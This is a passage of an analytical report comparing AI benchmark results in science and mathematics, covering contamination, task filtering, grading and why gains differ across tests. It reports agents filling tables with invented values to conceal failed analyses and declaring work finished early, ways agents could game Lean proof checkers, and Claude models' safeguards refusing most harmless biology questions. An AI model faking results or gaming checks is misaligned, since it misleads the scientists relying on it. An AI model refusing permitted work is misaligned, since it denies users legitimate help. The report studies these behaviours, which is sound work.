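| Version of ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
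|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| June–August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |

Both models do much worse on the new tasks. Contamination may have inflated the original scores, although the new tasks could also be harder. Astra still leads on the new version, where its odds of success are almost five times Sol's, compared with about seven times on the science leaderboard. If ExploitBench is a guide, contamination can make a model seem far more capable than it is without explaining much of the improvement from one model to the next. But ExploitBench tests finding software weaknesses, which is different from analysing melanoma images, and OpenAI ran the test itself.

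In biology, OpenAI published 100 new tasks two months after Astra's release. They test how well agents interpret raw data from routine laboratory work, such as ambiguous images and failed experiments. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that Astra also improved on Sol on these tasks. Astra can't have learned the published tasks from the internet before its release, but OpenAI wrote them and knew what they contained.

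A newer test of scientific programming also suggests real skill. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program before hidden tests scored it. Opus 5.5 beat the expert's solution on 86 of 100 tasks. This makes it less likely that the model's 63.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science merely reflects memorised answers. The result doesn't show how much the model had improved, because there is no score for Opus 5 on the same tasks to compare it with.

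### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the benchmark's 70 without using any of them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Terminal tasks suit this method because a program can grade each attempt. Several companies that helped build the Terminal-Bench benchmarks also sell such tasks to AI developers.

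Some of the results fit this explanation. Anthropic names terminal-based scientific and engineering work among the areas where Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 improved most over their predecessors. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's scores, as listed by TechSpot, rose from 42% for Fable 5 to 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a 1.7-fold increase in the odds of success. On the science benchmark, Anthropic's own figures show a 3.4-fold increase in the odds. For OpenAI's models, the odds rose 2.3-fold on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 6.3-fold on the science benchmark. Developers may have put particular effort into science tasks, but the filter could produce the same pattern, since reviewers chose the science tasks later and filtered them against newer models.

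Whether gains from this kind of practice should count as ability depends on what the model learned. The Raman agent failed because it didn't check the units or question a peak with a negative height. If training on similar tasks taught it to do both, it would be more useful to a physicist with a new spectrum. But an agent might also learn habits that only raise its test scores, such as assuming that every file in the folder matters or that a "blinded" dataset contains a planted fault. These habits could mislead it in real research, where many files are irrelevant and there may be no fault to find.

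One way to distinguish ability from practice is to give agents work that nobody designed as a benchmark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra scored 17 points lower on these tasks. Models that look equal on benchmarks can therefore differ considerably on unfamiliar work. These results are a good reason not to assume that all of the rise in science scores will carry over to a scientist's own projects, although they don't show how much of it comes from practice.

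### Spending, software and safeguards

Bigger budgets alone don't explain the rise in scores, even though models often do better when they can spend more time and money on a task. The full run with Opus 5.5 cost 30% less than with Opus 5 and 17% less than with Opus 4.8. Astra's run cost about 18% more than Sol's but used roughly a quarter as many tokens.

Prices aren't a perfect measure of computing, because a company can cut its price without making the model cheaper to run. Opus 5.5 used 19% more tokens than Opus 5, so it did somewhat more work for less money. The extra tokens alone seem unlikely to have raised the odds fourfold. The companies may also have spent far more on training the newer models, but that spending would have made the models more capable.

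Better software around the model could account for part of the rise. An agent working for hours can fill its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Codex used to handle this by repeatedly replacing earlier work with a summary, which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental option that lets the agent keep notes and search its earlier work. This would help with a long analysis, where the agent might need to recall, for example, why it rejected a model of the dust two hours earlier.

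The leaderboard doesn't show whether Astra's run used this option. OpenAI's own run, in a different setup, scored only 3.5 points lower, so the new feature is unlikely to explain most of the 46-point lead over Sol. A scientist who uses the whole agent would benefit from the feature regardless.

Some of the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could come from fewer interruptions by safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench triggered a safety refusal, after which the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch.

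The effect is probably small. If Opus 4.8 also took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's science trials and passed 10.5% of those, its usual rate, then Fable 5 passed about 24% of the trials it finished itself, compared with the 21.4% on the leaderboard. That difference would account for about 3 of the 18.6 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, or more if Fable 5 was especially good at the interrupted tasks. The takeovers don't explain any of the rise from Sol to Astra.

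### Version 0.2

Filtering and practice on similar tasks are the two explanations that could still account for much of the jump after August. Version 0.2 of the benchmark should help with filtering. Contributors had until 5 October 2026 to submit tasks for it, but it doesn't seem to have come out by early December. Dillmann's collection on Harbor Hub contains only the dataset of the original 70 tasks.

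Terminal-Bench plans to calibrate each release against the strongest models of the time and to retire saturated tasks. The best score will therefore probably fall when version 0.2 appears, much as Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to about 34% on 3.0. It may then rise quickly as new models come out. Plotting the scores from both versions as one line would falsely show a collapse in ability, followed by a recovery that is partly due to filtering.

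Running Opus 5 and Astra on the new tasks as well would be more useful. If reviewers use Astra to choose the tasks, the selection will handicap Astra this time. If Astra's odds of success were then still close to five times Opus 5's, that would be strong evidence that the improvement in September was real. A much smaller lead would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the first set of tasks exaggerated Astra's lead or that the second set understated it.

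## How these tests differ from mathematics tests

GPT-6 Astra fails about a third of the trials on Terminal-Bench-Science, but it solved all but one problem on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics. Mathematics tests differ from terminal science tasks in how a program grades answers and in how much an agent can learn about its answer before submitting it.

### Questions with one exact answer

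FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is harder. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems in that tier. Two are public and scores normally come from the other 41, so each of those is worth about 2.4 percentage points.

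Every problem has one definite answer, often a whole number or a formula. The model can reason, run short Python programs and use up to a million tokens. It then submits a small Python function that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The reasoning doesn't affect the score, so a correct guess based on a pattern earns the same point as an answer backed by a proof.

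Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 also rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in October 2025 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 31% (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 was at 88%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because in June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Exact answers are easy to compare, but the answer key can still be wrong. Across all tiers, 42% of the problems had errors, a larger share than the Terminal-Bench team had to repair in its general benchmark.

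OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions. The company could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the older version. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, so access doesn't seem to have helped that model.

### Proofs that a program can check

Most research mathematics consists of proofs, and a correct proof can take many forms, so graders have no single answer to compare it with. One solution is to use human referees. *First Proof*, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, needed thirty referees to review 39 written submissions in its second round.

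Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The author then writes the two numbers as 2k and 2m and shows that their sum is 2(k + m). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and results already proved. Most of those results come from Mathlib, a large shared library.

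In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to grade attempts at 68 unsolved conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. A model had to prove or disprove each one. The checker compiled each submission in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change, compared its statement with a trusted copy, and rechecked the whole proof with the kernel. It also rejected any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without these precautions, an agent could redefine a word in the conjecture to make it trivially true, or leave a gap and mark it with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. Astra resolved two conjectures under the benchmark's rules, and the other four models resolved none.

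A pass means the formal statement is proved, apart from the small chance of a bug in Lean or the checker. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have found a correct argument but failed to write it in Lean. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in the library.

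### Unsolved problems with checkable solutions

Epoch AI also has a benchmark of unsolved problems that doesn't use Lean. In FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems at the end of July 2026, the model has to construct something that nobody has found but that a program can check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. A computer can't feasibly search every possible grid, but it can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in a proposed one almost instantly.

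Each problem has its own checking program, and some of these programs provide only strong numerical evidence that a solution is correct. The programs can also be faulty. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their programs might have missed correct solutions (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists such changes). A program that can recognise the required object can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept.

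Requiring a checkable object favours some kinds of mathematics, particularly combinatorics and number theory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at such problems. Terminal-Bench-Science also accepts only checkable outputs, so it has a similar bias.

### What changes with scientific data

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Proof in Lean | Open Problems | Terminal science task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
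| What is given | A complete question | A formal statement and a library of results | A description of an object nobody has found | Data, software and a goal |
| What the agent must choose | A method | An argument and a way to formalise it | A construction | A method, plus assumptions about the data |
| What counts as correct | The stored answer | A proof that the kernel accepts | An object that passes the problem's own test | Files that pass the hidden tests, often within a tolerance |
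| Can the agent check itself first? | Partly | Yes, if it has Lean | Often, by writing its own test | Format and fit, but often not the result |

A well-written mathematical problem contains everything its answer depends on. Two mathematicians who disagree about the answer can compare arguments until one of them finds a mistake. The answer to a question about scientific data also depends on things the data may not settle, such as how an instrument behaves or which readings to discard.

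Suppose a quantity measures 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on four successive days, with an error of about 0.05 in each reading. A straight line that rises by 0.1 a day fits perfectly. Growth of 10% a day gives 1.00, 1.10, 1.21 and 1.33, which is also within the error. Twenty days after the first reading, the line predicts 3.0 and the growth curve predicts 6.7. An agent that tries only one of these models will see a good fit and no sign that the model might be wrong. It needs more data, or some knowledge of what is growing, to choose between them.

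Patterns can mislead in mathematics too, but the mistake is easier to expose. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, one to five points divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give at most 31, not the 32 that doubling would predict. A model with a Python tool could count the regions for six points and prove the doubling rule wrong. One point that misses the curve in a noisy dataset wouldn't prove the curve wrong, because it might only be a bad reading.

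Being able to check answers also affects how agents fail. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark run, Astra's 66 unsuccessful attempts all reached the spending limit without a verified proof, so nobody could mistake them for solutions. Without such a check, a science agent can accept a wrong answer and stop early, as the agent in the Raman task did. Extra time also helps an agent with Lean more, because the checker identifies the step that fails and the agent can keep revising until the proof passes.

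The contrast is weaker for some science tasks. In the chemistry task about molecular shapes, an agent can measure the distances and angles in its own output and compare them with the required values. In the Greenland task, it can confirm that its table has 40 rows, but it cannot calculate whether an expert would call a lake's drainage lateral.

### The mathematical tasks in the science benchmark

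The division between mathematics and science also exists within the benchmark. Of its 70 tasks, 17 are in the mathematical sciences, but only three of those are formal proofs. Dillmann describes an applied mathematics task about mean field games, which are models of large crowds in which each member responds to the crowd as a whole. The agent gets noisy records of how such crowds settle down. It has to work out the rules they follow, build a Koopman generator (a way of describing complicated motion with linear equations) and predict outcomes it hasn't seen. This takes advanced mathematics, but as in the example of the line and the growth curve, different rules may fit the records about equally well.

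One of the formal tasks is to prove a case of the finite free Stam inequality in Lean. The full theorem comes from *Finite Free Information Inequalities* (Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier, 2026). It concerns the roots of polynomials (the values of x where a polynomial equals zero) and applies when all the roots are real numbers.

The theorem uses a way of combining two polynomials of the same degree. Each root of one is paired with a root of the other, and the sums of the pairs are the roots of a new polynomial. The combination is the average of these new polynomials over every possible pairing. If one polynomial has roots 0 and 3 and the other has roots 0 and 4, the sums are 0 and 7 for one pairing and 4 and 3 for the other. The average of x(x − 7) and (x − 4)(x − 3) is x² − 7x + 6, which has roots 1 and 6.

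The inequality says how spread out the new roots must be. Garza-Vargas and colleagues measure crowding with a quantity Φ, the finite free Fisher information, which is proportional to the sum of 1/gap² over all pairs of roots. A single close pair makes Φ large, so 1/Φ measures how well separated the roots are. For polynomials p and q with combination r, the theorem is:

1/Φ(r) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)

With two roots, 1/Φ is a quarter of the square of the gap between them. The gaps in the example are 3, 4 and 5, and since 3² + 4² = 5², the two sides are equal. With three roots, the left side can be larger. Combining the roots 0, 1, 3 with the roots 0, 2, 3 gives roots at about 0.84, 3 and 5.16. The value of 1/Φ is about 1.10 for each original polynomial and 3.11 for the combination, which is more than the sum of the original two, 2.20.

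*When Finite Free Curves Split* (2026) explains the link to the original Stam inequality, which describes how adding independent random quantities changes information. Bell curves give equality there, and the Hermite polynomials play the same role here.

If an agent tested the inequality on a million random polynomials and found no exception, that might persuade a scientist, but Lean would require a proof that covers every case. Garza-Vargas and colleagues imagine the roots moving along a line, each pushed away by the others with a force of 1/gap. The speeds of the roots determine Φ. Combining two polynomials and then letting the roots move gives the same result as letting each polynomial's roots move for a suitable time and then combining the polynomials. This connects the root speeds of all three polynomials, and a theorem about convexity then gives the bound. An agent following this proof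 has to write each step in Lean and prove any result it needs that Mathlib lacks.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, a formal statement could mishandle repeated roots. If two roots coincide, the gap between them is zero and Φ should be infinite, but Mathlib defines division by zero as zero, so a direct translation of the formula would ignore that pair. With two copies of the polynomial with roots 0, 0 and 1, that translation gives a 1/Φ of 0.5 for each and about 0.22 for their combination, which makes the inequality false. The benchmark's task covers only polynomials with distinct roots, so this problem doesn't arise.

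The theorem was also well known to AI developers before the benchmark came out. It was Question 4 in the first round of *First Proof* (2026), and OpenAI produced a substantially different proof in February. A Lean version of OpenAI's proof existed by 18 September, when Garza-Vargas and colleagues revised their paper. A model that had seen either proof would have a big advantage. Its submission would still be a valid proof, but passing would be weaker evidence that the model could have found the argument on its own.

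### Two different rankings

OpenAI listed scores on both FrontierMath Tier 4 and Terminal-Bench-Science for five models in September 2026:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30.0% |

Astra leads on both tests, but the order of Fable 5, Sol and Opus 5 on the science benchmark is the reverse of their order on the mathematics test. If the order were random, this reversal would occur one time in six. Sol and Fable 5 are also almost tied on both tests, about two problems apart on one and two passes apart on the other.

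The comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is more informative. Opus 5 solved about six fewer of the 41 mathematics problems than Fable 5 but passed 18 more of the 210 science trials. Both differences are about two standard errors or slightly less, so luck could account for part of them. The selection of science tasks doesn't explain Opus 5's lead in science, since it should have lowered Opus 5's score.

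Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same mathematics score, but Fable 5.1 scores at least 18.6 points higher on the science tasks, even when both science scores come from the same source.

These five models are enough to show that a high FrontierMath score doesn't guarantee a high science score, but too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related in general. The correlation between the columns is 0.66, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The 95% confidence interval would run from −0.53 to 0.97 even if the models were a random sample, which they aren't, since three come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Without Astra, the correlation falls to 0.23.

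The table also can't show whether differences in scores come from the subject or the form of the test. FrontierMath has self-contained questions with short answers, while the science benchmark requires hours of work with files and software. A model that understands the science might still do badly on the science tasks because it manages long jobs poorly.

Developers' priorities may also matter. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had been better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall ability would suggest. Opus 5 seems to fit that pattern, but Fable 5 doesn't.

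### Whether mathematical skill carries over

The science benchmark provides a comparison in which the form of the test varies less. Subtracting the mathematical tasks from Dillmann's totals gives a score for the other 53:

| Model | 17 mathematical tasks | Other 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.3% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.4% | 19.5% |
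| Claude Opus 5 | 25.5% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.4% |

On the mathematical tasks, the top five models rank in the same order as on FrontierMath, apart from the tie between the two Fables. Terminal-Bench reported in August that mathematics was the only area where Opus 5 trailed both Sol and Fable 5. The subject, and not just the form of the test, therefore seems to explain part of the difference in rankings. The score differences are small, though. Opus 5 passed 13 of the 51 mathematical trials and Fable 5 passed 17.

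Formal proofs don't explain Astra's strength in this area. The three proof tasks account for only nine trials. Even if Astra passed all nine, it must have passed at least 32 of the 42 trials (76%) on the other mathematical tasks.

Mathematical skill does not seem to carry over fully to the other tasks. Fable 5 and Grok 4.7 each passed 28 of the 159 trials outside mathematics, but Fable 5 passed 17 mathematical trials and Grok 4.7 passed two. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nearly as well outside mathematics but passed no mathematical trials. It used about half its tokens on the 17 mathematical tasks, so it probably didn't fail them by giving up early. Grok and Gemini ran in different harnesses from Fable 5, which may have affected their scores.

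Fable 5.1's gains over Fable 5 were also mostly outside mathematics. It passed 21 mathematics trials, up from 17, and 63 trials in the other sciences, up from 28.

Across all 17 models on the leaderboard, however, scores on the mathematical tasks correlate with scores on the other tasks at 0.94, or 0.76 without Astra and Opus 5.5. This could mean that mathematical skill helps with other science, but it could equally mean that newer and larger models are better at almost everything. A developer could test this by giving one copy of a model extra training in mathematics alone, leaving another copy unchanged, and running both on the 53 other tasks.

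## Whether other science tests show the same rise

Most other science tests have risen much less than Terminal-Bench-Science. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks apart, have both taken that benchmark and at least four other tests of research work:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Five areas | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 6.3 |
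| GeneBench Pro | Genomics and medicine | 32.3% | 37.1% | 4.8 | 1.24 |
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% | 1.9 | 1.08 |
| BixBench3 | Computational biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 | 1.02 |

The BixBench3 scores come from the leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* page, and OpenAI reports the rest. For the tests that give partial credit, the odds are the credit earned divided by the credit missed.

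### Reproducing biology papers from raw data

Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI agents for research, released BixBench3 in August 2026. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 tasks, each based on a biology paper. The agent gets the study's raw data, its objective and a description of its methods, and has to reproduce the files behind the results. Each task has between 4 and 14 of these files, for a total of 138.

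In one task, the agent receives sequencing files from normal *C. elegans* worms and from two mutant strains in which the gene TCER-1 doesn't work. The files record the sequences of short fragments of RNA, the molecule that carries copies of active genes. The agent has to match each fragment to a gene, count the matches, and test which genes are more or less active in the mutants. It then does the same for small RNAs, which help regulate genes, and combines the two sets of results. A mistake in the matching affects every later table.

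The instructions name the tools, settings and thresholds to use, whereas in Terminal-Bench-Science the agent usually has to choose the method. The difficulty comes more from the amount of work. Each task has an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data, and the largest has 241. On average, an attempt took 6.8 hours, used 102 million tokens and cost $43. The most expensive attempt cost $525.

A program compares each artifact with the published version. For a table of gene activity, it might score whether the agent found the right genes and samples and how closely the numbers agree, then multiply the scores. An artifact passes if it scores at least 0.80. If an agent scored 0.92 for its list of genes and 0.86 for its numbers, with everything else perfect, the artifact would score 0.79 and fail. The task score is the share of artifacts that pass, and the benchmark score is the average over the 20 tasks.

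The best of the 13 models in August was Sol, with 48%. By the end of November, Gemini 4 Argon had raised the record to 52.3%. The scores of six models that also appear on the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard show how different the two tests are:

| Model | BixBench3 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.6% | 30.0% |
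| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.2% | 63.3% |

The BixBench3 score rose by 3.2 points from Opus 4.8 to Astra, or about two-thirds of one task. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, that could easily be luck. If a model's task scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, its average has a standard error of almost 7 points. But luck can't plausibly explain the lack of a rise as large as the one on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Astra's odds had been 6.3 times Sol's on BixBench3 too, it would have scored about 85%.

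### How the biology agents failed

Koch and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, read the record of every attempt and tag the failures it could back with evidence. The three best models each received 31 to 51 tags over the 20 tasks, and the two worst each received 102 to 117.

Some agents never got the necessary software or reference files working. Others stopped early, either running out of time or declaring the work finished before they had written all the files. In the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts, stopping early was twice as common as in all attempts, and repeating a failing command without trying to diagnose the problem was 2.2 times as common. Among the 65 best attempts, one stopped early and none got stuck repeating a failing command.

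Some agents also filled the required tables with invented or placeholder values, sometimes to conceal a failed analysis. This too was more common in the lowest-scoring attempts. Such a table would almost certainly fail on the benchmark, because the program compares it with the real one. But a biologist with new data would have to read the code or repeat part of the analysis to notice the false values.

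Agents used the right tool with the wrong settings less often in the worst attempts than in others. An agent has to get some way into an analysis before it can make this mistake, so the lower rate probably doesn't mean that weak models choose settings well.

The models did worst with the largest datasets. They averaged 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data, 34% between 50 and 100, and 10% above 100. Koch (2026) writes in *BixBench3*, a shorter account for Edison Scientific, that performance generally declined in later steps of the analysis, but the paper's figures don't show a steady decline. Agents passed 30% of the artifacts made directly from raw data, 44% of those one step later, and 24% of the rest.

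Opus 5 scored low because it didn't follow the required file format in three tasks. In one, it renamed columns, writing "Col-0" instead of the specified "col0_tpm", so the program treated the data as missing. Without those three tasks, Opus 5 scores 45.5% and Sol 45.8%. A biologist would have understood the table, but another program expecting the specified names might not have been able to read it. The improvement of about ten points from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore be mostly due to better formatting.

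### A possible ceiling on BixBench3

Ten models from six developers score between 46.0% and 52.3% on BixBench3. Two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 15.3% and 1.5%. When scores rise steeply and then level off near 50%, the test itself may be limiting them. Faults in SciCode caused most of a similar plateau on that benchmark.

The pass mark is one possible cause. Experts rated how well each of 25 artifacts, all made by one model, preserved the meaning of the original. The artifacts they considered good enough averaged 0.80, which Koch and colleagues made the pass mark. Unless those artifacts all scored the same, some scored below 0.80, so the test rejects some work that experts would accept. The published tables may also contain errors, or depend on a setting that the paper doesn't mention.

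These problems can't account for all the failures, because models with similar overall scores often succeed on different tasks. On a study of gene regulation in fruit flies, GLM-5.2 scored 50% and GPT-5.5 scored 25%, although their overall scores are close. If one model can reproduce an artifact, the grader isn't the reason another model fails to. The very low scores on the largest datasets also look more like a limit of the agents than a result of these problems. BixBench3 probably understates how much of this work the best agents can do, but they still seem to have plenty of room to improve. Asking biologists to regrade the artifacts that Astra and Opus 5.5 failed would show how much room they have.

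### Genomics and drug discovery

GeneBench Pro is closer to Terminal-Bench-Science, because the agent has to work out the analysis. OpenAI researchers Li and Ho (*GeneBench-Pro*, 2026) designed it to test multi-stage analyses, from checking raw data to making a practical decision, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. Koch and colleagues describe it as 129 problems with simulated data, little guidance and sometimes hidden errors. Each problem involves 3 to 13 statistical decisions that depend on one another, and an expert would need an estimated 10 to 40 hours to solve one without help.

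For example, an agent might have to notice that a laboratory processed samples from patients and samples from healthy people on different machines. If it missed this, a difference between the machines could look like an effect of the disease, and every later step would build on the mistake.

Astra's gain of 4.8 points equals about six problems. If each model attempted every problem once and the results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so there may have been no real improvement. Even if the true gain were two standard errors higher, about 17 points, it would be far below the 42-point gain on Terminal-Bench-Science.

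LifeSciBench covers a broader range of biology and drug discovery. It grades answers with expert-written rubrics rather than checking a single result. The rubrics give credit for sound reasoning, proper use of the evidence and decisions that a laboratory could act on. Astra and Sol scored practically the same.

Anthropic's strongest models have no comparable scores. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of both tests and its internal MedChemBench because the models refused most of the questions. Edison Scientific's score for Fable 5.1 includes answers from a substitute model.

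### Why the gains differ

The four smaller gains in the first table are all in biology, medicine or drug discovery. But the subject can't be the main reason these gains are smaller, because Astra gained as much over Sol on the life sciences tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science as on the whole benchmark.

Pass/fail scoring can make progress look larger. Suppose a task has eight steps and an agent passes only if it gets all of them right. An agent that gets each step right 83% of the time passes 22% of such tasks. At 95% per step, it passes about 66%. A test that gave credit for each step would show a gain of 12 points instead of 44.

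This could help explain the flat scores on LifeSciBench and BixBench3, which give partial credit. It doesn't explain the scores on GeneBench Pro, where an early wrong decision can also ruin the final answer. With eight decisions per problem, Astra's score there works out to 88% of decisions right and Sol's to 87%. Partial credit doesn't fully explain BixBench3 either. Going from 83% to 95% on each step multiplies the odds of getting a step right by almost four, and the same increase in odds would have raised Sol's 48% on BixBench3 to nearly 80%.

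The choice of tasks probably matters more. The Terminal-Bench team chose its science tasks partly because Sol and Opus 5 failed them, which lowered the older models' scores. Koch and colleagues chose papers with public data and enough published artifacts to grade. They also ran several models on the tasks, but to find and fix faults rather than to remove easy tasks. This may partly explain why Opus 4.8 had already reached 46% on their tasks but only 10.5% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Even if Terminal-Bench's filter tripled Astra's apparent advantage, as in the earlier invented example, Astra's odds on Terminal-Bench-Science would still be about twice Sol's after correcting for it, a bigger lead than on any of the other four tests.

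The harness could explain part of the gap on BixBench3. Edison Scientific runs every model in the same simple harness, unlike the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard. *BIABench* (2026), a paper about analysing microscope images, cites a biomedical test, BiomniBench, on which changing the harness affected scores more than moving to a new generation of models did. But OpenAI ran both models itself on GeneBench Pro, LifeSciBench and Terminal-Bench-Science, so the harness alone could hardly explain why the gains on those tests differed so much.

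The effect of training is harder to judge. OpenAI attributes Astra's progress in professional work partly to targeted training. On AutomationBench, a test of office software, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. If OpenAI also trained Astra on scientific terminal tasks, that would have helped most on Terminal-Bench-Science. Long biological analyses are less practical to train on, because one attempt at a BixBench3 task takes most of a working day.

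A weakness of this explanation is that OpenAI wrote GeneBench Pro and could have trained its models on similar problems with simulated data, which are easy to produce and grade. Either it didn't do this, or the training didn't help much.

The difference seems most likely to come from filtering and practice on similar tasks together, with a score ceiling adding to it on BixBench3. The rise on Terminal-Bench-Science could still be real. Astra may well have become much better at well-defined problems with moderate amounts of data, such as finding a crack from vibration measurements, and hardly any better at choosing statistical methods for messy genomic data. How much improvement scientists notice would then depend on their field.

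### Physics problems without data

Astra's gain on Terminal-Bench-Science was smallest in the physical sciences. CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test) also covers physics, but uses theoretical problems instead of files of measurements. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents it as a test of unpublished, research-level problems from across modern physics. The Decoder compares their difficulty to that of a capable graduate student's first independent project.

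The original version has 71 challenges, which Epoch AI says divide into about 190 smaller problems. Experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each challenge. An answer can be a set of numbers, a formula or a Python function, and a program grades it. These formats make guessing difficult. For example, if a problem asks for a function that shows how a particle's energy depends on a magnetic field, the function has to be right at every field strength, so a lucky guess at one value isn't enough.

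Version 2 has 70 challenges. Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of 40 for its Intelligence Index, so each challenge counts for 2.5 percentage points of the test score. Models get five attempts at each challenge, and Artificial Analysis submits the answers to an official grading server. The problems are private, so models are less likely to have seen them in training than to have seen the public tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science.

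Scores on the original version of CritPt cover the longest period. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 9.1%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 4.9%. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. Scores on version 2's hard subset will probably be lower. A higher effort setting doesn't help Fable 5.2 much. It scored 32.9% at the high setting and 35.4% at the maximum, slightly below its best result.

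On CritPt, the odds of a correct answer rose about 5.5-fold in roughly a year, doubling about every five months, compared with about every 32 days on Terminal-Bench-Science between May and September. The periods and models differ, and a year-long average could hide a sudden jump in September. Still, unlike BixBench3 and GeneBench Pro, CritPt shows a substantial rise on problems that models couldn't have found on the internet.

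Fable 5.2's predecessor solved 87.8% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. The best score on CritPt is less than half that, even though CritPt's answers are almost as easy to check. A test with exact answers can therefore remain hard. One possible reason is that physicists constantly have to decide which effects are small enough to ignore, which mathematical problems rarely require.

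### Chemistry, materials and false claims of success

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often agents wrongly report that they have finished. It tested twelve models on 97 tasks in chemistry and materials science. Apodex, which developed one of those models, created the test and has another 203 tasks that it hasn't released.

In one task, the agent has to work out when a reaction is finished from a photograph of a thin-layer chromatography plate. Chemists put small spots of a mixture near the bottom of such a plate and let a solvent rise through it, carrying some compounds further than others. They identify a compound by its Rf value, the distance it travelled divided by the distance the solvent travelled. Five of the eight lanes in the photograph hold samples taken at different times during the reaction. The starting line and the edge of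 the solvent are deliberately tilted, so the agent can't use one solvent distance for the whole plate. If the solvent travelled 80 millimetres in the first lane and 70 in the last, a spot that moved 35 millimetres would have an Rf of 0.44 in the first lane and 0.50 in the last.

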